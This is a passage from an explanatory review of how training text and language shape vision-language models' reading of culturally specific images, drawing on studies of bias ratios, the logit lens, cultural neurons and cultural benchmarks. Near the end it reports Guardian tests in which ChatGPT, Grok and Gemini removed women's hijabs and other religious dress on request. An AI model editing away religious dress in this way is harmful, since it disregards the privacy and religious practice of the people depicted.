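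*No Filter* gives a rough idea of how much English-only filtering contributes to the income gap. The English-only models scored 29.9% on Dollar Street's poorest households, those with less than $200 a month, and 62.4% on the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Without the filter, using translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points, about a sixth smaller. Accuracy improved on photographs from Africa and South America and fell on those from North America and Europe, so part of the narrowing came from losses in richer regions.

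More data has not closed the remaining gaps. Wang and colleagues report that going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs reduces disparities, and the gap between GeoDE's best and worst regions did narrow for all three model sizes. On Dollar Street, however, the gap between income groups narrowed by only 0.9 points for the small and large models and widened by 0.6 for the medium one. It stayed at around 30 points in every case, even though none of these models was trained on data filtered to English only.

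Better model designs have not closed the accuracy gap between richer and poorer households either. *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to predict how well a model will handle unfamiliar kinds of images. On a 1,600-image version of Dollar Street, the designs it favours are more accurate for every income group, but they gain more points on photographs from richer households.

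## How the language model shapes what is read into an image

Changing a filter changes which photographs a model learns from. Testing the argument's third premise, that models adopt the categories and associations in their training text, requires keeping the photographs fixed and changing the text. A researcher can do this by attaching the same image encoder to two different base language models, training both on the same photographs and comparing their answers.

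### Six models trained on the same photographs

Amith Ananthram and colleagues ran this experiment in *See It from My Perspective*. As base language models, they used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama2 and Baichuan2, each trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama2's training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan2's was a balanced mix of the two.

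Each language model was joined to the same CLIP image encoder, following LLaVA's recipe. The fusion stage used LLaVA's captions and instructions in English, in a Chinese machine translation, or half in each language. Two language models and three sets of fusion text gave six models. The language models' original weights stayed frozen to protect what each had learned from text, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

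The first task was to name household objects in photographs from Dollar Street. The second was to answer multiple-choice questions about photographs. The Western questions came mostly from the A-OKVQA dataset and the East Asian ones from CVQA. The third task used ArtELingo, a collection of 80,000 artworks, mostly by Western artists. Five English speakers and five Chinese speakers had each said which emotion a work evoked, and Ananthram and colleagues kept the works on which at least three speakers of a language agreed. They also analyzed works that English speakers found positive and Chinese speakers negative, or the reverse, as a separate group.

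To compare the models, they calculated a Western bias ratio:

Western bias ratio = score on Western examples ÷ score on East Asian examples

A ratio of 1 means the model does equally well on Western and East Asian examples, and 2 means it does twice as well on the Western ones. For the artworks, "Western" and "East Asian" refer to the speakers whose label the answer has to match.

The table gives scores in percent, with the Western score first, for the models with fusion text in one language. The prompt was always in that same language. The photographs in the first two tasks come from English-speaking countries and China, though A-OKVQA also includes some from the rest of Europe.

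| Task | Prompt | Llama2 scores | Llama2 ratio | Baichuan2 scores | Baichuan2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | English | 81.2 / 72.1 | 1.13 | 75.7 / 70.5 | 1.07 |
| Household objects | Chinese | 60.8 / 52.9 | 1.15 | 69.7 / 58.5 | 1.19 |
| Questions about photographs | English | 64.4 / 43.4 | 1.48 | 62.0 / 42.8 | 1.45 |
| Questions about photographs | Chinese | 51.0 / 34.1 | 1.50 | 55.5 / 47.6 | 1.17 |
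| Emotions in art, all works | English | 29.2 / 13.3 | 2.20 | 29.1 / 14.7 | 1.98 |
| Emotions in art, all works | Chinese | 23.3 / 12.8 | 1.82 | 36.7 / 31.8 | 1.16 |
| Emotions in art, opposite reactions | English | 24.9 / 7.2 | 3.45 | 24.1 / 8.9 | 2.71 |
| Emotions in art, opposite reactions | Chinese | 20.7 / 8.4 | 2.47 | 30.6 / 24.9 | 1.23 |

When the questions about photographs were in Chinese, replacing Llama2 with Baichuan2 lowered the ratio from 1.50 to 1.17. The Western score rose by 4.5 points and the East Asian score by 13.5. Baichuan2 is much better at Chinese, so it was likely to improve results somewhat on all the questions. The extra gain on photographs from China suggests that Baichuan2 also contributed something specific to them, though this may only have been vocabulary. For example, one CVQA question shows a fried dough stick and asks what food it is. The answer, youtiao,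 is a common word in Chinese text but rare in English.

English prompts are a fairer test of associations because both language models are good at English. With these prompts, the ratio for questions about photographs hardly changed (1.48 to 1.45). The ratio for emotions fell from 2.20 to 1.98 across all the works, and from 3.45 to 2.71 for those with opposite reactions. Ananthram and colleagues describe both reductions as significant, but their supplementary results give the second a p-value of 0.081, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first is significant, but it reflects a rise of only 1.4 points in agreement with Chinese speakers. This is some evidence that Chinese text changes how a model interprets pictures even when the user writes in English, but the effect is small and limited to emotions.

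Baichuan2 gave no significant benefit on household objects in either language, and its ratio was higher with Chinese prompts (1.19) than with English ones (1.07). This agrees with filtering experiments, in which recognizing ordinary objects seemed to depend mostly on the training images.

### Whose emotions should the model report?

The largest changes were in the emotions that the models attributed to art. With Chinese instead of English prompts and fusion text, Baichuan2's agreement with Chinese speakers rose from 8.9% to 24.9%, and its agreement with English speakers also rose, from 24.1% to 30.6%. If the model had only moved from an English point of view to a Chinese one, its agreement with English speakers should have fallen, because no single answer can match both an English speaker who finds a painting calming and a Chinese speaker who finds it sad. Some of the fall in the ratio must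 therefore come from a general improvement at the task.

A ratio of 1 is also a debatable target, given the tension Manea and Libovický describe between language neutrality and cultural awareness. Someone who asks how a painting feels may well want the reaction of a person who speaks the language of the question. The ideal ratio would then be above 1 for English prompts and below 1 for Chinese ones. None of the six models had a ratio below 1 with Chinese prompts, and even Baichuan2 agreed more often with English speakers.

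Fusing Baichuan2 with half English and half Chinese text, instead of English alone, raised its ratio with English prompts from 2.71 to 5.50 for works with opposite reactions, and from 1.98 to 3.40 for all works. With Chinese prompts, its ratio stayed close to 1.2. Llama2's ratio for all works with Chinese prompts fell from 1.82 to 1.40 when its fusion text included both languages instead of Chinese alone. Ananthram and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both languages learns to associate each language with its speakers' outlook.

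That is plausible, but the jump to 5.50 makes the change look larger than it is. Agreement with Chinese speakers fell by 4.9 percentage points, from 8.9% to 4.0%, and agreement with English speakers fell by 2.0. When the denominator is this small, a change of a few points can double the ratio. Mixed fusion text had no significant effect on questions about photographs or on household objects.

### What a falling ratio can hide

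A ratio can also improve while a model gets worse on both Western and East Asian examples. A model that scores 60% on Western examples and 40% on East Asian ones has a ratio of 1.5. If its scores drop to 35% and 30%, the ratio improves to 1.17.

Ananthram and colleagues gave five existing models English and Chinese prompts on two versions of each task, making 30 comparisons. Chinese prompts lowered the ratio of Western to East Asian scores in 15 of them, but in 13 of those 15, the East Asian score fell too. Qwen-VL, for example, went from 76.2% on Western questions and 62.1% on Chinese ones to 63.2% and 59.2%, which improved its ratio from 1.23 to 1.07. In the most extreme case, a version of LLaVA built on the language model Mistral almost stopped naming household objects correctly when prompted in Chinese. Its scores for the wider group of countries fell from 80.3% and 70.1% to 0.4% each,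 which still counts as a reduction in bias because the ratio fell.

Scores on East Asian photographs rose when prompts were switched to Chinese in only three of the 30 comparisons. Two were for mBLIP, whose base language model is multilingual, with gains of 2.2 and 1.2 points. The third was for LLaVA, whose score on Western photographs rose much more.

The ratio could also be above 1 for a model with no cultural bias if CVQA's questions are simply harder. A-OKVQA asks general questions about everyday scenes, such as what a dog is trying to catch, while CVQA's annotators chose pictures for their cultural relevance. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids much of this problem, so the fall from 1.50 to 1.17 is better evidence than either number alone. The artworks avoid it more completely, since the pictures that drew opposite reactions are the same for both groups.

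The two base language models differ in more than their mix of languages. Llama2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Baichuan2 has one of 125,000. Their developers tuned them on different human preference data and have published little about the content of the training text. Baichuan2 might have learned from more English text about China, which would help with Chinese photographs whatever the language mix. A stronger experiment would train one language model from scratch several times, changing only the share of Chinese text. Training on trillions of tokens is expensive, which probably explains why Ananthram and colleagues used two existing models instead.

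### Asking in another language

Later tests give mixed results on whether it helps to ask cultural questions in the local language. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-ASIA*, had people from eight Asian countries write questions about their own cultures, in ten languages in all, with matching English versions. Models often did better in English than in languages with little training text, but English's advantage shrank or reversed for Chinese and Japanese. On text-only questions about Korean culture, GPT-4o scored 71.4% in Korean and 68.8% in English. Zheng and colleagues suggest that culturally specific names are common in Chinese or Japanese text but rare in English, where they may not have a standard spelling.

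That would help to explain why other studies reach opposite results. *CulturALL* (2026), which tests language models on practical tasks in 14 languages, reports 36.4% accuracy with English prompts, about 8 points lower than with the original native-language prompts. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tests emotional reactions that differ between cultures, English prompts did best, and matching the prompt language to the culture brought no reliable gain. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports that models did worse on CVQA in local languages than in English, even when the content was specific to the local culture. A local language seems most likely to help if the model already handles it well and the answer depends on a local name.

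Language can also affect answers about pictures with no cultural content. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models invent details at markedly different rates in different languages, even when the images and the meaning of the questions are the same.

*Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (De Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) examined where in a picture a model matches a word. The study used 210 street photographs, 13 languages and 11 words such as "bus" and "bicycle", and the image encoder's output was the same for every language. The regions matched to Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish words overlapped less with the English regions than did the regions for more widely used languages. A larger model narrowed this gap for Arabic but widened it for Basque and Luxembourgish. The strongest match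 in each picture was still, on average, 94% as strong as in English, so a developer could not detect the gap by looking for weak matches. However, the study used English as the standard of comparison, so low overlap shows disagreement with English and not necessarily error.

A preference for English can also lead a model to choose a false description over a true one. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tested this with 953 pairs of photographs that differ in a single detail. In one pair, a person feeds a giraffe over a fence in the original and an elephant in the edited version. Each model received one photograph from a pair, along with an incorrect caption in English and a correct one in another language. Most of the 12 models leaned towards the English caption, especially when the correct one was in Azerbaijani, Slovak or Czech.

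Poor knowledge of those languages explains some of these errors, but Manea and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain all of them. Google's Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English, even though it matched pictures and captions reasonably well in most of the other languages. Alibaba's Qwen 3 had almost no preference for English, so the bias isn't inevitable.

The models rarely made this mistake when the two captions described unrelated pictures. Pairs that differed only in "small" and "tiny" produced many more errors than some pairs that named different animals. The influence of English apparently matters most when both captions fit the image about equally well. That could be true of "violin" and "erhu", but the photographs in this test are everyday scenes, mostly from North America, so it doesn't show what happens with culturally specific objects.

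### English words inside the model

Ananthram and colleagues also looked inside their models to find out why Baichuan2 benefited so much more from Chinese. A language model keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in its input, including the positions that hold parts of a picture. Each of the model's layers updates these hidden states in turn. After the last layer, the model multiplies a hidden state by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary.

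The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step early. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gives a version that can be written as:

p(layer l) = softmax(W · h_l)

Here h_l is the rescaled hidden state at layer l, W is the final matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities, as in CLIP's zero-shot formula. The result gives the words that would be most probable if the model stopped at that layer. These words are usually easier to interpret from the middle layers onwards.

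Ananthram and colleagues applied the lens to the models' hidden states for artworks with opposite reactions, and kept only tokens with a probability above 40%. They matched each token to a common word and counted the English and Chinese words. The Llama2 model they had trained to answer in Chinese could write fluent Chinese about a picture, but its last layer gave 51,387 English words and 135 Chinese ones. The last layer of the corresponding Baichuan2 model gave 22,363 English words and 12,905 Chinese ones.

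Ananthram and colleagues also compared the words with the reasons people had given for their emotional reactions. In the last layer, Llama2's words were 1.76 times as similar to English speakers' reasons as to Chinese speakers', and Baichuan2's were 1.30 times as similar. The researchers conclude that Baichuan2 uses culturally Chinese associations. But its words were still closer to the English speakers' reasons, so the numbers support only the weaker conclusion that its associations are less English than Llama2's.

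There are also reasons to be careful with the word counts. The lens can only return tokens in a model's vocabulary, and Llama2's smaller vocabulary was designed for mostly English text, so Chinese words are less likely to appear whatever the hidden states represent. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that the lens often turns parts of a picture into punctuation or words like "a" and "in". Removing a general bias towards text from the hidden states produced words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" instead. A count of English words could therefore include many that are unrelated to the picture.

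The logit lens also misses much of what the hidden states contain. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states for pictures with those the language model produces when it processes words in whole sentences. Across 15 models, this method found interpretable words for 68% of the picture positions sampled, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The sentences were nearly 3 million English image captions from Visual Genome, so the results can't show whether Llama2 has Chinese associations that the logit lens missed. Repeating the comparison with Chinese captions might show this.

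*LinguaMap* (2026) summarizes several studies in which text-only models such as Llama2 also seemed to work through English-like representations, even when the input and output were both in other languages. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) offers a less worrying interpretation, proposing that models place equivalent words, and also pictures, close together in a shared space, which the logit lens displays in whichever language dominated training. An English word in the middle layers may then be only a label for a concept that many languages share. This would do no harm for a dog or a chair, but it could for an erhu if the model learned too little about the instrument to give it a separate place in that space.

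### When LLaVA replies in English

Vision-language models also sometimes reply in English to questions asked in another language. In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (2024), Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues asked four LLaVA-style models questions in 14 languages, either with a picture or with a written description of it. The models were usually less likely to answer in the language of the question when given the picture. The probability fell by 6 to 14 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, and by 43 to 53 points for a smaller model based on Gemma.

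This is surprising, since a picture isn't in any language. The cause could be the language model, CLIP's training on English captions, or LLaVA's own training data, more than 99% of which is in English. Hinck and colleagues trained 14 versions of LLaVA to tell these possibilities apart. Switching to a language model good at Chinese reduced the loss by 17 points for Chinese questions, and switching to one good at German reduced it by 7 points for German questions.

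Their other changes increased the loss. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, raised it by 20 points for Chinese and 11 for German. Machine-translating the training data raised it by 16 and 37 points. Hinck and colleagues suggest that poor translations, or a mismatch between DINOv2 and the language models, might be responsible.

Hinck and colleagues then tried to correct the problem inside the language model. They took the hidden state for "Describe this image in detail" in the user's language, subtracted the hidden state for the same sentence in English, and added the difference to the model's hidden states about a third of the way through its layers. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, this cut the average loss from 8.5 points to 3.0. They conclude that the problem is in the language model. The experiment shows that it can be corrected there, but the large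 effect of replacing CLIP suggests that the image encoder matters too.

A reply in the wrong language may still be correct, as when a model answers a Chinese question about a picture of an erhu player with "She is playing an erhu." Hinck and colleagues also measured accuracy, but their results were too uncertain to show whether any of the changes affected it. Their study is therefore good evidence that the language model influences the language of the reply, but it provides very little evidence about whether the language model misreads the picture.

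### Categories that no picture taught

*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) shows more cleanly that knowledge can pass from text to pictures. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues connected DINOv2 to small Qwen3 language models, froze both, and trained only the projector between them. The training questions were about specific things, for example "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version, no picture came with a correct broader label such as "animal" or "bird".

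The models nevertheless identified the broader categories in new pictures well above chance. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, so the knowledge that a koala is an animal must have come from the language model. When Xu and colleagues replaced the language model's learned representations with random ones, the models still learned to recognize koalas but did little better than chance on the category "animal".

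They then changed which pictures went with each name. In one version, "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. Performance fell to chance, although a language model simply applying the rule that a crow is a bird should have found birds in the kayak pictures. In another version, they shuffled names only within a category, so that "crow" might go with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles. The models then did about as well as with the correct names. Their knowledge from text helped only when the pictures in a category resembled each other.

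All the questions were in English and none was about culture, but the experiment suggests how a language model could help with an erhu. In the fusion stage, a model might learn to recognize erhus and a few related instruments by name without learning that they are all huqin. If its language model had already learned this from text, it might supply the category, since the instruments look alike. It would probably help less with a category such as "wedding gifts", whose members may not look alike. Xu and colleagues also kept every specific name in the training data, so their results don't suggest that a model can learn from text to recognize an instrument it has never been shown.

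### When expectations override the picture

The same knowledge can mislead a model. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes earlier work in which language priors, the expectations a model learns from text, helped with reasoning but often misled models on tasks that depended on careful perception. With the concert photograph, a model could answer "violin" because of the stage or "erhu" because of the musician's dress, even if the instrument is partly hidden.

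In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict what the models expect. They found that information about the unexpected object reaches the answer in the second half of the network, through a small set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. When they removed these heads, the models answered according to their prior expectations. Strengthening the heads corrected the answers for only 12 to 33% of the pictures that those expectations had overridden, and none of the edits they made to the pictures helped. So even if the image encoder has captured the two strings of an erhu, a clearer photograph might not change the answer.

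Wording can change a model's answer even when the model has interpreted the picture correctly. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) first checked that five models could answer questions about the visual evidence, then reworded the text that came with the picture without changing its meaning. Some of the models' final answers changed, but their answers about the evidence did not. By analogy, a model might correctly report that an instrument has two strings and a bow that runs between them, and still answer "violin" when the user asks what kind of violin it is.

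None of these three studies is about culture, so their results may not carry over directly to culturally specific images. Many tests of priors use images that contradict common knowledge, such as a dog with three legs, whereas an erhu on a stage is only less common in English text than a violin. A model that has learned about both instruments has two competing expectations. To test for this kind of error, a researcher could show a model the same erhu in a Beijing opera house and in a Vienna concert hall. If the model's answer changed with the setting, the prior would be a better explanation than a failure to recognize the instrument.

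### Where cultural knowledge is stored

If the language model supplies cultural knowledge, switching off the right part of it should cause errors about a particular culture. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, using three models and CVQA questions from 25 cultural groups. They recorded which neurons (individual units in the language model's layers) were most active for one group compared with the others. Then they switched off 1% of the neurons for each group in turn and tested the models on new questions.

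| Model | Change in accuracy, same culture | Change in accuracy, other cultures | Change with random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −5.5 points | −0.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Pangea | −4.3 points | −0.7 points | not clearly reported |
| LLaVA-1.6 | −1.4 points | −0.6 points | −0.5 points |

In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, switching off the neurons linked to a culture hurt performance mostly on that culture. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL could no longer identify tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery, but it still could when random neurons were switched off instead. The effect was much weaker in LLaVA. All the questions were in English, so the neurons can't just be ones that process Marathi or Chinese text.

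The neurons may still respond to the question more than to the picture. CVQA's questions and answer options can contain local names, and Zhao and colleagues counted activity at both text and image positions. Repeating the test without the picture would help show which one the neurons respond to. Their location is also uncertain. In Qwen2.5-VL they clustered in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of 28, but the pattern varied with the method used to select them. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem in text-only models. Its method placed neurons for Chinese culture mainly in the shallow to middle layers, while another method placed them deeper.

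Zhao and colleagues' results show that some of the knowledge needed for cultural questions is in the language model. They did not examine the image encoder, and a model may also need an encoder that can distinguish tilgul from other small round sweets.

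## Errors on culturally specific objects, dress, rituals and gestures

The fourth premise of the argument is that models misread culturally specific images in ways that more varied language would reduce. Researchers have documented many misreadings, but most of their tests use only one language. These tests can show that a model was wrong, but not whether another language would have helped. They can still distinguish between kinds of mistakes, which is useful because a model that never learned the word "erhu" requires a different fix from one that can name the instrument but misinterprets the performance.

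### Four kinds of error

A model may fail to name what an image shows. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, showed nine models photographs of Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in south-western China. None ever named it correctly.

A model may also name a Western look-alike, as when it calls an erhu a violin. In the same study, when the smaller version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL model could not identify a fire, it tended to label the fire as Britain's Guy Fawkes Night or America's Burning Man.

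Some answers are correct but too general. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) gave Pixtral-12B a photograph of a Roman statue that the museum identifies as a Muse. The model titled it "Standing Female Figure".

Finally, a model can identify something correctly but misjudge what it means. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test in which ChatGPT recognized a woman's hijab in a picture but edited it out, explaining that this changed a head covering.

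More varied captions could plausibly teach a model the names it lacks, since it learns most names from captions, and adding non-English captions helped most with landmarks. They might also make the model less likely to name a look-alike instead. A vague answer is harder to judge, because "a stringed instrument" may be the best answer the model can support, and most users would prefer it to a confident but wrong "violin". Captions are least likely to help with meaning, because few of them explain what a thing means to the people who use it.

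### CVQA and CulturalVQA

The format of a test determines which of these errors it can detect. Two widely used tests, CVQA and CulturalVQA, take opposite approaches.

CVQA's annotators chose photographs for their cultural relevance, and its multiple-choice questions come in a local language and in English. Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, report that it has 5,239 samples, 31 languages and ten categories. CulturalVQA is smaller, with 2,328 samples from 11 countries in five categories, and its questions are open-ended.

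A multiple-choice question includes the correct name among its options, so it cannot show whether a model could have produced that name itself. It also prevents vague answers unless one is among the options. Kadiyala and colleagues report that the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, dropped by 19.6% on CVQA without the answer options. Some of that drop probably comes from the format, since removing the options also removes lucky guesses, and a marking program may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

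Comparing countries is risky with either CVQA or CulturalVQA. Each country has its own pictures and questions, so a low score may mean that a model knows little about the country or that the country's annotators wrote harder questions. Comparing languages is safer in CVQA, because the photograph and the meaning of the question stay the same. Models scored lower on CVQA in local languages, which is evidence against the idea that asking in English causes the errors, although the models may have been worse at reading those languages. CulturalVQA is an open-ended test in one language, so it cannot measure an effect of prompt language. Neither test varies the language of the training text, which is what the premise is about.

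### Festivals, rituals and wildfires

Yu and colleagues chose fire for their study because it appears in celebrations, rituals and disasters. Of their 77 photographs, 30 show Western festivals, 37 show non-Western festivals and 10 show emergencies such as wildfires. They asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 for the name and general category of "the cultural event or tradition shown in this image". The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of these models.

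| Event | Place | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man | United States | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| Las Fallas | Spain | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Lewes Bonfire | England | 70.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Guy Fawkes Night | Britain | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| Samhuinn | Scotland | 6.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Inti Raymi | Peru | 42.9 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Sadeh | Iran | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
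| Huobajie | China | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Emergencies | Various | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 |

The models did badly on the non-Western festivals, but they did almost as badly on Samhuinn, a Celtic festival in English-speaking Scotland. GPT-4o and all four Claude models recognized every picture of Las Fallas, in Spain. If the amount of English text were the main factor, the models should have done better on Samhuinn than on Las Fallas. A festival's fame seems to fit the scores better. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to imbalanced training data but did not measure how often any of the festivals appears in it.

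Some of the percentages are based on very few pictures. The scores for Guy Fawkes Night are all multiples of a third, so there may have been only three photographs of it. Lewes Bonfire is also a Guy Fawkes celebration, so a model could lose a point for giving a broader but correct name. The paper also includes an explanation, marked as illustrative, in which GPT-4o correctly identifies Huobajie, although it scored zero on that festival.

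Several models also labelled emergencies as festivals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified one fire as Las Fallas, and the smaller Qwen model identified a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night. Judging by the scores, this happened in about 10 of 90 answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the question made this mistake more likely because it presupposed a cultural event. They wanted to test whether a model would resist a misleading question in a worst case, and they suggest that later studies simply ask what the image shows.

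The study cannot show that language caused any of these errors, because Yu and colleagues used a single English prompt and the models differ in far more than the languages of their training data.

### The same dish in front of different streets

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *World in a Frame*, used food to test how much models rely on an image's setting. They took pictures of 247 dishes from 30 countries and used image-editing models to place each dish on a plain white background, beside a second dish, in front of a street or landmark, or in a scene with both. People checked the resulting images, about 23,000 in total. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to name the dish and the country most closely associated with it.

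Compared with the white background, accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points for the dish's name and by 1 to 14 points for its country. Streets and landmarks lowered accuracy more than a second dish did. A busier picture might be harder for any model, so the direction of the errors is more informative than the drop. On average, 15% of the answers about the country changed to the country of the added dish or background (26.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL), and another 12% changed to a different country on the same continent. Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5 overall but switched to the country of the added dish or background more often.

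The models evidently used the setting as evidence about the food. That is often sensible, since most food that people photograph in Japan is Japanese, but it fails for a ramen shop near the Eiffel Tower. Misleading settings affected the models' answers about a dish's name less than their answers about its country of origin. This suggests that a model can recognize a dish and still infer its origin from the background.

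Backgrounds from many parts of the world attracted answers, so a Western bias does not explain these shifts well. When landmarks and streets were added, the wrong answers clustered around countries such as Mexico and Japan. On the white background, by contrast, the models often assigned African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American ones to the United States. Kim and colleagues describe this as a bias towards countries with plentiful data. They had no comparable figures for images, so they used the amount of text in a country's language as a rough guide.

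The experiment isolates the effect of the background by keeping the dish and the question the same, so the setting must cause the shift. It does not test the effect of language, which also stayed the same.

### Plates, chopsticks and gestures

A picture shows a guest at a Japanese celebration giving the host a plate decorated with four fish. The fish are easy to count, but the gift may cause offence because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. In a second picture, the plate has three fish and the gift is harmless. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 3,272 pairs of pictures like these, covering greetings and gestures, gifts, dining, festivals and public behaviour in 16 countries.

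Yerukola and colleagues began with descriptions of social norms from three text-based tests and used GPT-4o to select those that a picture could show. Image generators produced most of the pictures. For some pairs, a program edited one picture to make the other, for example by changing a red envelope to a yellow one. Only 7.2% of the pairs came from searches for real photographs, because pictures of the right behaviour were hard to find. The researchers then recruited 212 people from the 16 countries to label the pictures, and kept fewer than 40% of the candidate pairs.

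The question names the country and asks whether the behaviour is culturally significant, offensive or neutral. A model gets credit only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly. To find out where the models went wrong, Yerukola and colleagues repeated the test with a written description added to each picture, and again with the description alone. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

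| Input | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 25.3 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 18.5 |
| Picture and description | 32.7 | 37.8 | 30.8 | 27.5 |
| Description only | 40.8 | 45.3 | 32.7 | 32.4 |

Random guessing among the three labels would get both pictures right in 11% of pairs. A model could do better without any cultural knowledge by never choosing "offensive". In 63.7% of the pairs, one picture is significant and the other neutral, so guessing between those two labels would get about 16% of all pairs right. The average of 18.5% is barely higher. The small Qwen model may have benefited from a similar pattern of answers, since it was very poor at identifying offensive behaviour but still matched GPT-5.2 on pairs.

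The models did better with a text description than with the picture, which suggests that they missed the relevant detail in the picture or failed to connect it with what they had learned. The comparison favors text, though, because a description such as "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" singles out the relevant detail, whereas a photograph also shows the tablecloth and the guests. Yerukola and colleagues treat the scores with descriptions as upper bounds.

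Even with the description, GPT-5.2 got fewer than half the pairs right. This test had no images, so the errors must come from the language model, not an image encoder. The model may not have learned the norm, or it may have failed to apply it. Either explanation would fit the argument that text shapes how models interpret pictures, but the text need not have been in the wrong language, since a norm that people rarely write down will be scarce in any language.

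The regional results fit the usual account of Western bias better. The models did worst on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and better on Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil. A direct test of language would give the same models the same descriptions in Japanese, Swahili or Hindi. The study did not include such a test, so it can attribute some of the errors to the language model but not to English.

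### Which clothes count

In a test published on 1 October 2026, a Guardian reporter gave AI assistants then in public use an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused, citing the need for consent, but produced a picture of the woman with her hair uncovered when the reporter asked for her to look more "western". Claude replied that it could not edit images and would not make this edit anyway, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026).

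The reporter also asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, and both refused. ChatGPT explained that taking off a dress would expose the body. Grok described removing the hijab as "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change", SmarterArticles reports. Later in the conversation, ChatGPT acknowledged that exposing a woman's hair could seriously violate her privacy or religious practice.

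So the assistants did recognize the hijab, and ChatGPT at least could state what it means to many of the women who wear one. The test shows which clothing ChatGPT and Grok judged to matter. They treated a garment that covers the body as off limits but not one that covers the hair, and a woman who wears a hijab might judge differently.

Language might have contributed to that judgement, for instance if English text more often treats a headscarf as an accessory, but the test does not show that it was the cause. Nobody reported repeating the requests in Arabic or Turkish. Company rules are at least as likely an explanation. SmarterArticles points out that developers base many of their image rules on the idea of non-consensual intimate imagery, which concerns nudity and sex. An assistant that followed such a rule closely would protect the dress but not the hijab, whatever text it had been trained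 on.

ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Gemini removed the habit too, and it removed the turban when the wording changed. These results do not fit a simple division between Western and other dress either.

Other image tools have removed hijabs without being asked to. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the newspaper from a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. The most likely cause is a tendency of the image generators to add hair, which they may have learned from portraits that mostly show it. This fault in generating images does not show how a model would describe the same photographs.

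### From brushwork to philosophy

Art criticism requires more interpretation than answering a question about norms. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 7,410 artworks with critiques by specialists, covering eight groups, including Chinese, Western, Islamic, Indian and Korean art. Its lead author, Haorui Yu, also led the fire study. The test extends Panofsky's scheme to five layers: visual features, technique, symbolism, historical context and aesthetic philosophy. For a Chinese ink painting, naming the plum blossoms belongs to the first layer, and explaining that they stand for resilience belongs to the third.

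Each tradition has its own list of 25 to 30 topics that a good critique might cover. A program searches a model's critique for keywords and calculates its coverage:

coverage = topics found in the critique ÷ topics on the tradition's list

Yu and colleagues tried this on 336 artworks and five models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives coverage in percent.

| Model | Visual features and technique | Symbolism, history and philosophy | Difference |
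|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2 | 58.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 85.6 | 54.3 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.3 | 48.2 | 36.1 |
| GLM-4V-Flash | 78.4 | 40.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.1 | 46.8 | 40.3 |

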